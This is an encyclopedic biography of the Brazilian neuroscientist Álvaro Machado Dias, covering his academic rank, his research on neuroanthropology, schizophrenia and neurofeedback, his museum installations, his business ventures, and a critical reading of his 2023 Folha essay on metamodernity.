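# Álvaro Machado Dias: Brazilian neuroscientist, UNIFESP professor and futurist

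## Training and early research in São Paulo, to 2012

Álvaro Machado Dias is a Brazilian neuroscientist who teaches at the Federal University of São Paulo (UNIFESP), is a partner in research and innovation firms, and writes for the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo*. His scientific papers appear under the shorter name Dias. His early papers, from about 2009 to 2012, cover topics including religious trance, schizophrenia and the treatment of depression. He wrote them while attached to two public universities in the city of São Paulo, UNIFESP, which grew out of a medical school, and the state-run University of São Paulo (USP).

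### Degrees and titles

Research training in Brazil begins with a master's degree, normally about two years of courses and a dissertation, followed by a doctorate, which takes about four more years and ends in a thesis. A post-doctorate is a later period of research that confers no degree, although Brazilian CVs often list it beside the degrees. *Livre-docência* is an academic title above the doctorate. Candidates with a doctorate earn it by public examination, usually by defending a thesis or a body of work, giving a trial lecture and having a panel assess their career. USP requires the title of its associate professors. At federal universities such as UNIFESP, someone with a doctorate can become an associate professor without it, so "associate professor, *livre-docente*" refers to both a post and a separate academic title. The highest post is *professor titular*, usually translated as "full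 professor".

Sources differ on Machado Dias's academic rank. The Museu do Amanhã's *Álvaro Machado Dias*, a profile in the online collection of a science museum in Rio de Janeiro, lists him as "Professor Associado Livre-Docente" at UNIFESP. FAPESP's *Alvaro Machado Dias*, a page kept by the São Paulo state agency that funds research, lists him as "full professor". He may have been promoted between the two texts, or "full professor" may be a loose translation. The FAPESP biography comes from the Lattes curriculum, the national online CV that researchers fill in themselves, so it does not independently confirm his title.

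FAPESP lists a PhD and a post-doctorate, and the Museu do Amanhã adds a master's, but neither profile includes a university, year, thesis title or supervisor for any of them. The museum's English text mistranslates the Portuguese and attributes all three qualifications to UNIFESP's business school. In the original, "mestre, doutor, pós-doutor" are separate items in a list, and the business school belongs to the next item, a teaching post. FAPESP's funding records are more reliable, and as of August 2025 they list two completed research grants and one completed scholarship in Brazil. The agency awards scholarships at every stage from undergraduate research to the post-doctorate, so this one does not establish the date of the doctorate.

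*The foundations of neuroanthropology* (February 2010) lists Dias at the Department of Neuroscience and Behaviour at USP's Institute of Psychology. A year later, *A New Neurofeedback Protocol for Depression* (Dias and van Deusen, 2011) gives his affiliation as UNIFESP, with a postal address at LIM-21, the psychiatric neuroimaging laboratory of USP's medical school. These addresses show where he worked but not whether he was a doctoral student or a post-doctoral researcher, since both would sign from the same department.

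### Neuroanthropology

The 2010 article is an opinion piece in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Neuroscience*. Machado Dias submitted it in December 2009, the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar reviewed it, and the journal accepted it within two months. It discusses neuroanthropology, a newly named field. E. D. Lewis of the University of Melbourne had coined the term for the study of how culturally specific practices and experiences relate to brain activity, and other researchers had begun to write as if the field already existed. Machado Dias was sympathetic to neuroanthropology but thought it still had to justify being treated as an independent field.

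Drawing on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, Dias held that a new field gains authority by opening lines of research that no existing field can fully describe. Many anthropologists already worked within evolutionary neuroscience or social neuroscience, which studies the brain correlates of social cognition and abilities. They shared the questions, methods and theories of the natural sciences, so Dias saw no reason to count their work as a new tradition. He thought neuroanthropology would be new only if it took on problems that matter to social anthropologists. Those problems depend on local circumstances, which neuroscientists tend to treat as incidental but anthropologists treat as conditions that define a practice.

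He tested the idea on embodiment, the experience of one's own body. Brain research had linked embodiment to the insula, a region that, together with the anterior cingulate, is also active in long-term meditation, yoga and rituals with the psychoactive drink ayahuasca. An anthropologist can mention that finding in a study of ritual, and a social neuroscientist can discuss it as a finding about the brain. In 1990 the anthropologist Thomas Csordas, writing about healing among charismatic Christians in North America, had asked what made their specific experiences of the divine and of evil unique to that setting. Neither use of the finding answers his question. Csordas wrote that physiological accounts of trance or catharsis "do not take us very far" unless one takes trance as an end in itself. Machado Dias accepted the objection and asked the new field to overcome it.

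He then proposed five questions for research:

1. Do the brain changes of a mystical experience differ between communities with similar practices?
2. Does a spiritual leader's brain in trance differ from a follower's, and if so, is the difference only the one that social status produces in a city?
3. Does speaking in tongues resemble ordinary language in the brain?
4. Do groups that use ritual drugs show different patterns of activation from groups that do not, and do different drugs go with different rites?
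5. Does a drug act differently on someone in a hospital scanner and on someone inside the ritual, with the scanner taken into the field?

On this account, neuroanthropology includes comparisons between roles within a community or between communities, but not studies of the brain correlates of embodiment in general.

That boundary is usable, but it is less certain whether the five questions meet the standard he took from Csordas. Most of them look for a difference in brain activity between groups of people. Csordas could reply that a difference between a leader's brain and a follower's is one more physiological fact about trance and does not explain what the rite means. The question about the scanner comes closest to what anthropologists care about, because its variable is the setting, but it is also by far the hardest to carry out.

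### A two-stage model of schizophrenia

Two years later, Machado Dias tried to combine two other bodies of research that had developed separately. In *The Integration of the Glutamatergic and the White Matter Hypotheses* (Dias, 2012), he proposed a sequence of brain events running from the onset of schizophrenia to its chronic stage. He was the sole author and listed both UNIFESP and LIM-21 as affiliations. The paper is a literature review with a theoretical model based on it, and contains no new patient data.

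Machado Dias began with the contradictions among studies of the schizophrenic brain. One meta-analysis found a loss of grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies of neurons, in the medial temporal areas on both sides of the brain. Another, which covered only patients in their first episode, found no relevant loss. Some studies found too little activity in the prefrontal cortex during mental tasks, and others found too much. Machado Dias suspected that differences in the stage of the illness explained much of the disagreement, and that a good model would have to show what changes first.

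Dias took his first stage from the glutamate hypothesis of schizophrenia. Glutamate is the brain's main excitatory transmitter, and the NMDA receptor is one of the proteins through which neurons respond to it. Some NMDA receptors act on inhibitory neurons that restrain the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. If these receptors work poorly, the inhibitory neurons release less of their own transmitter, GABA. The pyramidal cells are then less restrained, and free glutamate rises to levels that can damage cells. The original evidence was that phencyclidine (PCP) and ketamine, which block NMDA receptors, produce symptoms like those of schizophrenia in healthy people. One study that Dias cited used a computer to compare the speech of volunteers on ketamine with that of patients and found marked similarities. Another argument for the hypothesis was that medicines based on the older theory, which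 blames a dopamine imbalance, do little for the cognitive problems or for "negative" symptoms such as withdrawal and loss of motivation.

The second stage concerned white matter, which consists largely of axons, the long fibres that carry signals between neurons, and oligodendrocytes, the cells that wrap those fibres in insulating myelin. According to the white-matter hypothesis, schizophrenia is a failure of communication between brain regions. Much of the evidence comes from diffusion tensor imaging, an MRI technique that tracks how water moves along the fibres. Water in healthy tracts moves mostly in one direction, but this pattern is weaker in many patients, especially in the tracts that link the frontal and temporal lobes. Machado Dias acknowledged that the scans cannot show whether a patient has fewer axons or thinner myelin. He also noted that the brain's associative areas gain most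 of their myelin only in the second decade of life, when the risk of schizophrenia rises.

He linked the two hypotheses through glutamate's toxicity and through a gene, Neuregulin-1. Experiments on rodents had shown that axons release glutamate within the white matter and that oligodendrocytes, the cells that make myelin, have NMDA receptors, so excess glutamate can reach and harm these cells. Something similar happens in periventricular leukomalacia, a white-matter injury of premature babies that follows a shortage of oxygen. Neuregulin-1 was then a leading candidate for schizophrenia risk. Rodents with reduced activity of the gene had fewer working NMDA receptors, and other rodent studies found that oligodendrocytes depend on the gene. In people, one variant was associated with differences in the white matter of the medial frontal lobe.

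The order of the stages is based on when each change appears. In adolescents at high risk of schizophrenia, researchers had found raised glutamate-related compounds in the medial temporal areas before any illness began. In unmedicated patients in a first episode, the extent of grey-matter loss correlated with the levels of such compounds. In white matter, by contrast, one study found normal connectivity at onset in the corpus callosum, the fibre bundle that joins the two hemispheres. Another, covering several more tracts, found no severe damage at onset and a decline as the illness became chronic. A third found that patients' frontotemporal tracts deteriorated with age after onset, while those of healthy controls stayed stable.

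Dias used this order to explain how patients get worse. Weak NMDA function first disturbs small groups of closely connected neurons, which he called motifs, and causes specific deficits. Long-range connections still work, so the brain can compensate by using other pathways. White-matter damage then prevents this compensation. The patient's thinking and sense of self become fragmented, and a crisis that might have passed becomes a chronic disorder.

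The model is elegant, but its parts fit together awkwardly. Memantine, which protected oligodendrocytes in one of the experiments he cited, blocks NMDA receptors, but so do PCP and ketamine, which bring on the symptoms. For the model to hold, the same brain must have both too little receptor activity on inhibitory neurons and too much glutamate around the oligodendrocytes. This is possible, since the first may cause the second, but Machado Dias pieced the sequence together from separate studies of rodents, newborns, post-mortem tissue and living patients, none of which followed all of it. He said himself that studies were still needed to confirm the connection with premature babies.

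Later research supports the first stage better than the sequence. *Schizophrenia*, a review of the disorder's biology and treatment by Gong, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes the same route from weak NMDA receptors through inhibitory neurons to an over-excited cortex. It adds genetic evidence that did not exist in 2012. A comparison of 24,248 patients with 97,322 other people found ten genes in which very rare variants sharply raise the risk, and at least two of them, GRIN2A and GRIA3, belong to glutamate signalling. The review's account of genetic risk does not include neuregulin-1, which was central to the 2012 argument. Glutamate has also not displaced dopamine, although Machado Dias thought the dopamine explanation was losing support. Brain scans show raised dopamine production in patients and in people who have not yet had a first episode, and the review treats the two systems as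 complementary parts of one network.

Newer evidence on white matter partly fits Machado Dias's model. Scans have found abnormalities in people at high clinical risk of psychosis and in people in its early stages, so at least some of the damage seems to appear before or around onset, which makes the order of events in the model less clear. The abnormalities can also continue to develop over the course of the illness, as he expected. Gong and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not establish white-matter dysfunction as a primary cause, though Machado Dias had not claimed that it was one.

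### Neurofeedback and magnetic stimulation

His experimental papers from these years were more modest. Most concern neurofeedback, a kind of training in which people watch or hear a live signal from their own brain and try to change it. Usually, electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity (EEG), and software turns it into something like a car race or a melody. The car speeds up, or the music plays properly, when the person's brain waves stay within a chosen range.

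*A new neurofeedback protocol for depression*, which Dias wrote with Adrian van Deusen of Itallis Communication, a US company, set out to combine existing methods. It counted twenty-one articles on the subject, only six of which had original experimental results. All six reported positive results, but this could also be because failed trials went unpublished. The most common protocols trained either the balance of alpha waves between the two hemispheres or the ratio of theta to beta waves in the left prefrontal cortex. The new protocol trained both at once and added training to reduce one band of beta waves, with the aim of lowering anxiety.

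*A new neurofeedback protocol for depression* called its test a clinical trial, but the test had one participant. A later review, *EEG Neurofeedback for Major Depressive Disorder* (Oprea, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2026), classes it as a case study of a 42-year-old woman who took no medication and had ten one-hour sessions, with no follow-up. Her emotional profile and self-esteem improved. Much of the gain came in the first sessions, which Oprea and colleagues take as a sign of a possible placebo effect. Without a comparison patient, the study could not show whether the training, her expectations or natural recovery caused the improvement. The paper concluded fairly cautiously that further research with the protocol was worthwhile.

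Fifteen years later, the field has not moved far beyond that point. Oprea and colleagues found only eleven studies they could include among 1,299 database records, and in these 175 patients received active neurofeedback. Two were randomised controlled trials, with 23 and 14 patients, and neither was blind. The studies generally reported fewer depressive symptoms after training, but the improvement did not reliably coincide with a change in the brain waves that the training was meant to alter. This is a problem for any protocol based on the idea that particular waves need correcting, including the 2011 one.

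A second project used hemoencephalography (HEG), which gives people feedback on changes in blood flow to the brain rather than on electrical activity, usually through a sensor on the forehead. In *Clinical Efficacy of a New Automated Hemoencefalographic Neurofeedback Protocol*, Dias, Van Deusen and colleagues (2013) applied HEG to cognitive enhancement. The paper has a 2012 copyright but went online in January 2013. The researchers followed one person for a year and made EEG brain maps in three phases as a check independent of the blood-flow signal. They also ran a controlled trial in neurologically healthy adults, measuring success with a working-memory test, and described it as the first controlled trial of HEG.

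The abstract calls the technique "clinically promising" but says it is too early for a final evaluation. It gives no sample size or figure for the improvement, so this claim is hard to assess. A single memory test on healthy adults is also weak evidence for clinical use. The reference list includes earlier HEG work that Machado Dias and van Deusen presented in 2010 at conferences in Acapulco, Istanbul and Cluj-Napoca, the last of these a case study of a patient with Alzheimer's disease. It also includes his 2009 experiment on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. One of his co-authors on that experiment, Eduardo Oda of USP, also worked on the HEG paper.

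Machado Dias appears to be the second of ten authors, after M. L. Myczkowski, on an October 2012 paper about magnetic stimulation of the brain in postpartum depression. Psychiatrists treat depression with courses of this stimulation, in which a coil held against the head sends repeated magnetic pulses into the cortex, where they set off small electric currents. The paper examines the treatment's effects on clinical, social and cognitive performance. It is the one original research paper listed on *Professor Alvaro Dias*, an author page on the site of the medical publisher Dove Press, which doesn't give the study's design, number of patients or result. The page has no affiliation to confirm that this is Machado Dias, but the name and the initials "AM" fit, and the Museu do Amanhã includes neuromodulation, the alteration of brain activity from outside, among his fields of work.

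## Professorship, exhibitions and consulting

At UNIFESP, Machado Dias coordinates two lines of research, one on decision-making and the other on brain stimulation, the subject of the 2012 paper on postpartum depression. Both belong to LiNC, a clinical neuroscience laboratory at the university's medical school, the Escola Paulista de Medicina. Outside the laboratory, he has worked on two art installations and become a partner in several companies.

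### The post at UNIFESP

According to the Museu do Amanhã, Machado Dias teaches undergraduates and graduate students at UNIFESP's business school, and graduate students in psychiatry. His main subject, how people choose, is relevant to both business and psychiatry. Neuroeconomics, one of the fields in his profile, uses experiments and brain recordings to study choices that involve money, risk or delay. Psychiatrists also study such choices, because people with addiction or depression often weigh rewards differently from healthy people.

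FAPESP lists the medical school as his institution but does not name a department. The agency takes this affiliation from his latest funding proposal, so it is better evidence of his research base than the biography beneath it, which comes from his own CV. The biography adds that he is a principal investigator at LiNC and a researcher at LIM-21, the USP laboratory named on his 2011 and 2012 papers.

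The two research grants and the scholarship in FAPESP's records are harder to connect with particular work, because the agency's summary gives only the number of awards, not their titles, dates or amounts. FAPESP sends proposals to outside reviewers, so the grants show that other scientists thought two of his projects worth funding.

Machado Dias also directs the Center for Advanced Studies in Decision-Making at UNIFESP and leads a group on decisions and social abilities under CNPq, the federal research council. The museum's profile also lists him as affiliated with NAPNA, a support centre for applied neuroscience at USP's medical school, and with a national institute for the developmental psychiatry of children and adolescents. It is unclear how much work each of these roles involves. Brazilian researchers commonly belong to several such networks, and a research group may consist of one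 professor and a few students.

Some of the memberships in the profile sound more prestigious than they are. The Association for Computing Machinery gives the Turing Award, as stated in the profile, but people who work in computing join by applying and paying dues. The "MIT" innovation panel belongs to the magazine *MIT Technology Review*. He is also an editor of *Frontiers in Neuroscience*, which is closer to his field and where editors handle the peer review of submitted papers.

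### Associate or full professor

His rank differs between Portuguese and English sources. The museum's Portuguese profile lists him as an associate professor, and his byline on *Metamodernidade está nos permitindo vencer o ceticismo* (Dias, 2023), an article about cultural trends for *Folha*, was "professor livre-docente da Unifesp". In English, Rio2C (2024), a creative-industries event in Rio de Janeiro, lists him as a "full professor", as does FAPESP.

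Years can pass between becoming *livre-docente* and becoming full professor. One radiologist at USP's Ribeirão Preto Medical School reached the first title in 2008 and the second in 2013. A 2012 law allows associate professors at federal universities to be promoted to *professor titular*, so Machado Dias could have been promoted between the *Folha* article of July 2023 and the Rio2C event of June 2024. He could also have been promoted earlier, because a full professor keeps the title of *livre-docente*.

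A loose translation is the more likely explanation. Someone who had reached the top post would normally use "professor titular" in a newspaper byline, and English has no word for *livre-docente*, so "full professor" is an easy substitute. "Associate professor" is therefore the safer description of his rank, at least up to mid-2023. A promotion order from UNIFESP would settle the question.

### Inhotim and "social EEG"

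According to his biography on the FAPESP page, Machado Dias co-authored an installation in 2013 at Inhotim, a museum of contemporary art and botanical garden in the state of Minas Gerais. The biography describes it as the first artistic installation involving neuroscience in Latin America and the world's first demonstration of "social EEG". It does not name the work or his co-authors, or explain what visitors did or what the equipment measured.

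"Social EEG", which is not a standard term, probably means recording the brain activity of two or more people at the same time while they interact. Researchers call this hyperscanning, and they look for activity in one brain that follows or matches activity in another. Spiegeloog, an Amsterdam psychology magazine, compares the effect to a handshake, in which the two hands remain separate but no longer move independently. Two people who watch the same flashing light will show similar activity even if they ignore each other, so an experiment needs a comparison, such as pairs who see the same thing without interacting. An artist doesn't need this comparison as long as nobody takes the display as proof of a connection between the participants.

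If this is what the term means, the claim to a world first is doubtful. *Research Topics*, a page on a brain-mapping research site, describes an art series in which two people sit at an eight-sided table wearing crowns shaped like octopuses, each with more than 300 LEDs. Computers read the participants' EEG and set the colours of the LEDs, which show each person's activity and how similar the two are, mostly in indigo. Two volunteers walk around in crowns that receive the same signals. The series began at the Beall Art Center in 2012, a year before Inhotim, although its first version may have differed from this one.

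That series was not the only precedent. Zioga (2017), in a doctoral thesis on art that uses several people's brain activity, notes that most works in art and entertainment that use brain activity rely on one participant. But Zioga also found earlier examples with more than one person at a time, mainly installations, computer games and musical performances.

Another 2013 work, a large installation called *My Virtual Dream*, used neurofeedback, which Machado Dias had studied. Visitors entered it on 5 October at the Nuit Blanche festival in Toronto. Medical Xpress (2015) reported that they were also taking part in a scientific experiment, and that the organisers planned a world tour starting in Amsterdam.

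The claim might still hold in a narrower sense, for instance if "social EEG" meant a particular way of combining a group's signals. The claim about Latin America is more plausible, and none of these foreign works counts against it. The only support for either claim is a biography drawn from Machado Dias's own CV.

### Encephalon and the Cube of Thought

The same biography credits him as co-author of Encephalon, which it calls the "world's biggest neuroscience installation", at the Museu do Amanhã. Encephalon is probably the Cube of Thought, a 2015 work in the museum's catalogue. The entries for that work credit Machado Dias and his colleagues with its brain imagery but do not use the name Encephalon.

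The cube is seven metres on each side and stands at the end of the museum's section on the Earth. The Museu do Amanhã's *Exhibition installation* describes an exterior of cut metal sheets and a curtain of LED lights, mostly in green, blue and lilac. Each of the four outer faces shows a different image of synapses, the connections between neurons. Visitors can use an interactive table by the entrance, with interviews, texts and graphs about the brain, before entering through a velvet curtain on the right. Inside, mirrors cover the walls, black glass columns display pictures and texts about human culture, and a soundtrack plays from the ceiling. A second interactive table stands near the exit.

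The Museu do Amanhã catalogues the lights on the outside of the cube separately, as *Videoinstalação externa Cubo do Pensamento*. Small lamps turn on and off to represent synapses while slow instrumental music plays for three minutes and three seconds. Neither catalogue entry mentions recording visitors' brain activity, so the cube is an exhibit about neuroscience, whereas the Inhotim work, to judge by the term "social EEG", used a neuroscientific measurement as part of the art.

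Machado Dias's role in the cube is fairly clear, though the two entries describe it slightly differently. According to one, his team at LiNC conceived the video installation, and according to the other, the decision-making centre he directs supplied the images of synapses. In both, he is responsible for the imagery on the outside, not for the whole cube.

The museum lists thirteen people and nine organisations as co-authors. They include Luiz Alberto Oliveira, the physicist who was the museum's curator, the exhibition designer Ralph Appelbaum, and two other neuroscientists, Miguel Nicolelis and Suzana Herculano. The museum was generous with this credit, as Nicolelis, the psychiatrist Benilton Bezerra Jr. and the anthropologist Luiz Fernando Dias Duarte also appear as interviewees, and the organisations include audio companies and a flooring manufacturer.

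The museum does not call the cube the world's biggest neuroscience installation. The claim would also be hard to test, because "biggest" could mean floor area, volume or something else, and it is unclear whether a display of brain images belongs in the same category as a work that records brains.

### Companies

The *Folha* byline of July 2023 describes Machado Dias as a *sócio*, or partner, of Instituto Locomotiva and WeMind. In Brazilian company law, a *sócio* owns part of a business, although people also use the word loosely for a senior colleague. The Museu do Amanhã profile also uses the word, and ends its list of his companies with "e outras" ("and others"). None of these profiles gives the size of his stakes.

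Rio2C listed Machado Dias as a partner in both Instituto Locomotiva and WeMind in June 2024, but it is unclear when he joined either firm. Instituto Locomotiva is an opinion research firm that surveys people about what they think, buy and expect, and sells the findings and advice based on them. WeMind, whose full name Rio2C gives as WeMind Innovation Office, is an innovation consultancy. Such firms advise companies on which technologies to adopt and how to organise the change. This overlaps with his academic interests, which the museum says include artificial intelligence, blockchain and ways of introducing technology in medicine, the pharmaceutical industry and other companies.

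Rio2C adds a third company, MetaHuman, without describing its business. The *Folha* byline from eleven months earlier does not mention MetaHuman. He may have joined in between, or the byline may have listed only some of his companies. Epic Games, the American video-game company, has a tool of the same name for making digital people, but Rio2C does not connect the two.

Machado Dias was lead scientist of Rhizom, a blockchain project, according to his biography on the FAPESP page. A blockchain is a record of transactions shared by many computers, which follow common rules for agreeing on each new entry so that no single owner has to maintain it. An undated article by CriptoTendencias, a Spanish-language cryptocurrency site, describes Rhizom as a new open-source platform created in Brazil. Rhizom probably launched around 2019 or 2020, because the article links to a story about the Libra Association.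 The body behind Facebook's planned digital currency had that name only in those years.

Rhizom offered its own blockchain and tools for other developers to build payment systems or digital identities on it. It promised zero fees and more than 100,000 transactions a second, compared with fewer than ten for Bitcoin. CriptoTendencias concluded that Rhizom solved the "blockchain trilemma", the difficulty of making a system fast, secure and decentralised at once.

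The article does not justify that conclusion. Its figure for speed comes from a list of the platform's features, not from a test. Its evidence of decentralisation is that the network can process a lot of data without clogging, but that concerns speed, whereas decentralisation depends on how many independent parties run the network. On security, the article reports that an attacker would have to corrupt at least 66 per cent of the network. In many systems that need a two-thirds majority to agree, an attacker needs that share to approve whatever it likes, but only just over a third to halt the network.

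Machado Dias's biography describes Rhizom as "Latin America's biggest blockchain project". The CriptoTendencias article does not include this claim or mention him, so the project's size and his role in it rest on his own CV. The article also describes what the platform was meant to do, which is not evidence that many people used it.

### Futurism and commercial interests

Rio2C introduces Machado Dias as a "neuroscientist and futurist". The title "futurist" requires no degree or examination. In his case it seems to mean someone who identifies social and technological trends early and explains them to companies and the public. The museum's profile lists the future of work, social relations and mental health among his subjects.

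At the start of the 2023 *Folha* article, Dias said that a forecaster has to describe what a trend consists of and anticipate when it will stop being a passing fashion and become dominant. He argued that almost all lasting trends begin in a niche, then gain strength among influential people who are willing to translate new ideas for a wider public or sort the good ones from the bad.

This is a reasonable description of how ideas spread, but it is less useful for prediction. Even if nearly every lasting trend had influential early supporters, many failed ones may have had them too. Blockchain had many prominent advocates around 2019, but so did many projects that came to nothing. Forecasting from this pattern would also require knowing how often trends with influential supporters fade.

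His commercial interests matter most when he writes about how quickly companies or workers must adapt to new technology. An innovation consultancy can sell more when executives believe change is urgent, and a research institute benefits when they are unsure what the public wants. His work at Rhizom is likewise relevant to his comments on cryptocurrency. None of this shows that his business interests shaped a particular opinion, and *Folha* disclosed his partnerships in Locomotiva and WeMind beside his name. The 2023 byline did not mention Rhizom, but his work there may have ended by then.

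## Newspaper columns and public commentary on AI

Machado Dias had a column in *Folha* by July 2023. His essay of 2 July on metamodernity, some theorists' name for the cultural period after postmodernism, ends with an invitation to read the column's next articles. Eleven months later, Rio2C (2024) listed him as a columnist for both *Folha* and CBN, a national news radio network. Neither text gives a start date for either role. It is unclear whether he still held either in late 2026, or whether he had earlier written for the web portal UOL. The Rio2C profile doesn't mention UOL, but it lists only the posts he held at the time.

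The metamodernity essay is a useful example of how he argues in public, though it does not discuss AI. It makes large claims about why ideas spread and why people came to distrust science, and readers can check some of them against history.

### How ideas last

Dias opened the essay by describing how a trend moves from a niche to influential supporters. This is the first half of a model that he went on to reject. In the second half, the trend spreads widely, usually with little practice or critical thought behind it. It then survives if it meets a practical or existential need and if people keep working to improve and promote it. He attributed the essence of this model to Gartner, a technology research and consulting firm. Gartner's best-known version is the hype cycle, a curve showing how people's expectations of a new technology peak soon after it appears, collapse when it disappoints,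 and recover to a steadier level as people learn what it is good for.

Dias thought this a poor guide to how one set of ideas replaces another. In his view, an idea becomes part of the culture if it forms connections, which he called synapses, with the other important changes of its time. Sometimes these connections produce a "brain", his metaphor for the spirit of an age. This spirit no longer depends on any one of the ideas that formed it, and it shapes what people find acceptable, want and consider good taste. New ideas that suit it spread more easily. If events disappoint the expectations of the age, its spirit weakens, fashionable trends lose popularity, and others can take their place.

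Video calls offer some support for this theory. They were a minor habit for years and became routine when a pandemic sent office workers home who already had laptops and fast internet. But anyone can find connections afterwards. In 2021 a supporter of digital art tokens could have pointed to cheap credit, distrust of banks, online gaming and people stuck at home, and the market still collapsed the next year. To predict anything with the theory, Dias would need a way to weigh the connections before anyone knows the outcome, and he did not offer one.

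### From modernity to postmodernity

His main example of a connected age was the generation from 1910 to 1930, when psychoanalysis, relativity and quantum mechanics became famous. Dias listed them alongside the First World War, the fall of the great empires, a pandemic, the aeroplane, penicillin, radio and modern art. He thought a shared belief in unifying principles and final theories characterised the period. His examples were relativity in physics and, in philosophy, the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, Ludwig Wittgenstein's early book on logic and language.

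The dates are imprecise. Aeroplanes were flying before 1910, and penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928, did not come into general medical use until the 1940s. More importantly, the list shows only that many things happened at about the same time, not that they were connected. Dias did not show, for example, that relativity helped psychoanalysis gain followers.

He then turned to decision-making, his own research subject. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a set of axioms for rational choice. Someone who obeys them acts as if choosing the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. According to Dias, faith in such universal schemes declined after people took stock of Hitler's racist pseudoscience and saw that totalitarian programmes of every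 sort had appeared rational. He thought it no coincidence that, from the mid-1950s, the theory lost ground to evidence, first from the French economist Maurice Allais, that people's choices vary with context.

In the usual version of Allais's objection, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Nobody who obeys the axioms can have both preferences. If u(1) and u(5) are the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, and nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference requires u(1) to be greater than 0.10 × u(5) + 0.89 × u(1), and therefore 0.11 × u(1) to be greater than 0.10 × u(5). The second requires 0.11 × u(1) to be less than 0.10 × u(5).

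This explains the change in decision theory without appealing to the cultural mood of the time. People's choices didn't match the pattern the theory implied, and psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later built a field on similar findings. That field also fits poorly into an account of a move toward postmodernism, because its researchers run controlled experiments to find biases that most people share, and so are still looking for general laws. Expected utility has also remained a standard tool in economics.

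Dias dated the first signs of postmodernism to the 1940s and said it took clear form in the 1970s. He described it as a reaction against the arrogance of late modernity. In his account, it typically rejected essences, certainty and capital-T Truth, and favoured irony. He found it in the pop art of Andy Warhol and Roy Lichtenstein, who both celebrated and criticised mass production, and in Frank Gehry's Walt Disney Concert Hall in Los Angeles, which plays with the senses and ignores the idea that architecture should follow universal rules.

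His account centers on the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard. In 1979 Lyotard took up the idea of language games from Wittgenstein's later work, which are uses of words with their own rules, such as giving orders or telling jokes. As Dias read him, Lyotard gave every way of understanding reality the same worth, except for the grand narratives of modernity, which he condemned. On this view, people who disagree are playing different games, and they have no neutral way to settle the matter. Testing rival views against evidence doesn't help, because the test belongs to the rationalist game.

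Dias credited the period with putting "Western" and "peripheral" thinkers on an equal footing and with dismantling the eugenic stories that grew out of European travellers' accounts of the tropics. He was sure it had improved the lives of women, Black and mixed-race people, Indigenous people and LGBTQIA+ people, and he did not treat it as a mistake.

His complaints begin with art, which he thought had become a sterile industry serving gallery owners and other businesspeople. One of his two examples is Damien Hirst's shark in formaldehyde. The collector Charles Saatchi paid Hirst to make the work and later sold it, but Dias wrongly wrote that Hirst had bought it for £50,000 and sold it for $8 million. The other example is a cartoon ape that sold for $3.4 million in 2021, together with a certificate of ownership on a blockchain. Despite his role in the Rhizom blockchain project, Dias used a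 prominent blockchain product here as an example of cultural decline.

### Distrust of science

In the essay, Dias blamed postmodern doubt for recent politics. He argued that the rejection of Western rationalism soon became distrust of science, because postmodernists thought science served the powerful. He wrote that this distrust helped explain why it was so easy during the pandemic to convince unwary people that vaccines could be instruments of control. He also wrote that the habit of giving an Instagram post the same weight as an editorial in a major newspaper came from Lyotard's words.

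He made a similar argument about Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019 to 2022. By his account, Bolsonaro and his sons had no political project and organised supporters in WhatsApp groups by what those supporters rejected, a technique the family learned from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Dias thought this would have been impossible if people had wanted more than negation.

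The evidence for all this is thin. Residents of Rio de Janeiro rioted over compulsory smallpox vaccination in 1904, seventy-five years before Lyotard's book. Distrust of vaccines can therefore arise without postmodernism, and the essay offers no comparison to show that postmodernism made it worse. A survey could test whether people who had studied postmodern theory, or who held its main ideas without having read it, were more likely to refuse a vaccine. As for Instagram, a simpler explanation is that the app shows a newspaper's post and a stranger's post in the same format, one after the other.

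The account of Bolsonaro is hard to reconcile with Bolsonaro's campaign slogan, "Brazil above everything, God above everyone", which appeals to two grand narratives, nation and God. Dias seems to have partly recognised this, since elsewhere in the essay he wrote of "our Talibans and arsonist cowboys", apparently the religious right and ranchers who burn forest, and called their values pre-modern. Both descriptions could be true of a mixed movement, but he did not say which voters each one described.

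Lyotard is also hard to blame. His 1979 book, a report on the condition of knowledge for a council of the Quebec government, described a loss of faith that he believed had already happened. By Dias's own theory, the spirit of an age comes from many connections and then becomes independent of each, so one philosopher's words can hardly be the source of how people read Instagram. Elsewhere Dias stretched the postmodern label further by listing Francis Fukuyama's "end of history" among the period's exhausted ideas. Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy was the final form of government, which is the kind of grand narrative that postmodernists reject.

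It would be easier to defend the weaker claim that decades of academic suspicion of science may have left some educated people with less to say when others attacked vaccines. That is plausible, and researchers could test it with interviews, but it would make postmodernism a minor cause.

### The announcement of a new period

Dias believed that people had grown tired of, among other things, deliberately obscure theories, art by people who cannot draw a cube, and the idea that homeopathy and surgery are parallel discourses in the treatment of cancer. He saw a new period beginning that would keep the useful lessons of postmodernism, such as respect for minorities and for the experience of people outside Cambridge or the Sorbonne. He named several signs of this period, including more sincere art, rapid growth in writing about the future, and the arrival of climate catastrophe on the global agenda.

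He took the name for the period and the phrase "pragmatic idealism" from Timotheus Vermeulen and Robin van den Akker, two Dutch cultural theorists whom he called pioneers in identifying the period. Their 2010 account is less optimistic than his. They described artists who swing between modern enthusiasm and postmodern irony. According to the headline of the *Folha* essay, metamodernity is allowing people to overcome scepticism. Editors often write newspaper headlines, but Dias also wrote in the text that concern about the climate was defeating scepticism, which had until recently been "the dominant force".

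Dias gave no figure or comparison for any of his three signs. Writing about the future may well have been growing, but a professional futurist is likely to see more of it than most people do. He said others had noticed the same fatigue but did not name them at that point.

Dias also writes in the essay that it introduced the concept of metamodernity to Brazil. He gave no support for this, and a single earlier Brazilian article, thesis or exhibition text would refute it. An earlier use would not be surprising, since Vermeulen and van den Akker's essay had appeared thirteen years before and Brazilian scholars of art and literature read theory in English. He may have meant that he was the first to bring the idea to a general newspaper audience, which is more likely but also unproven.

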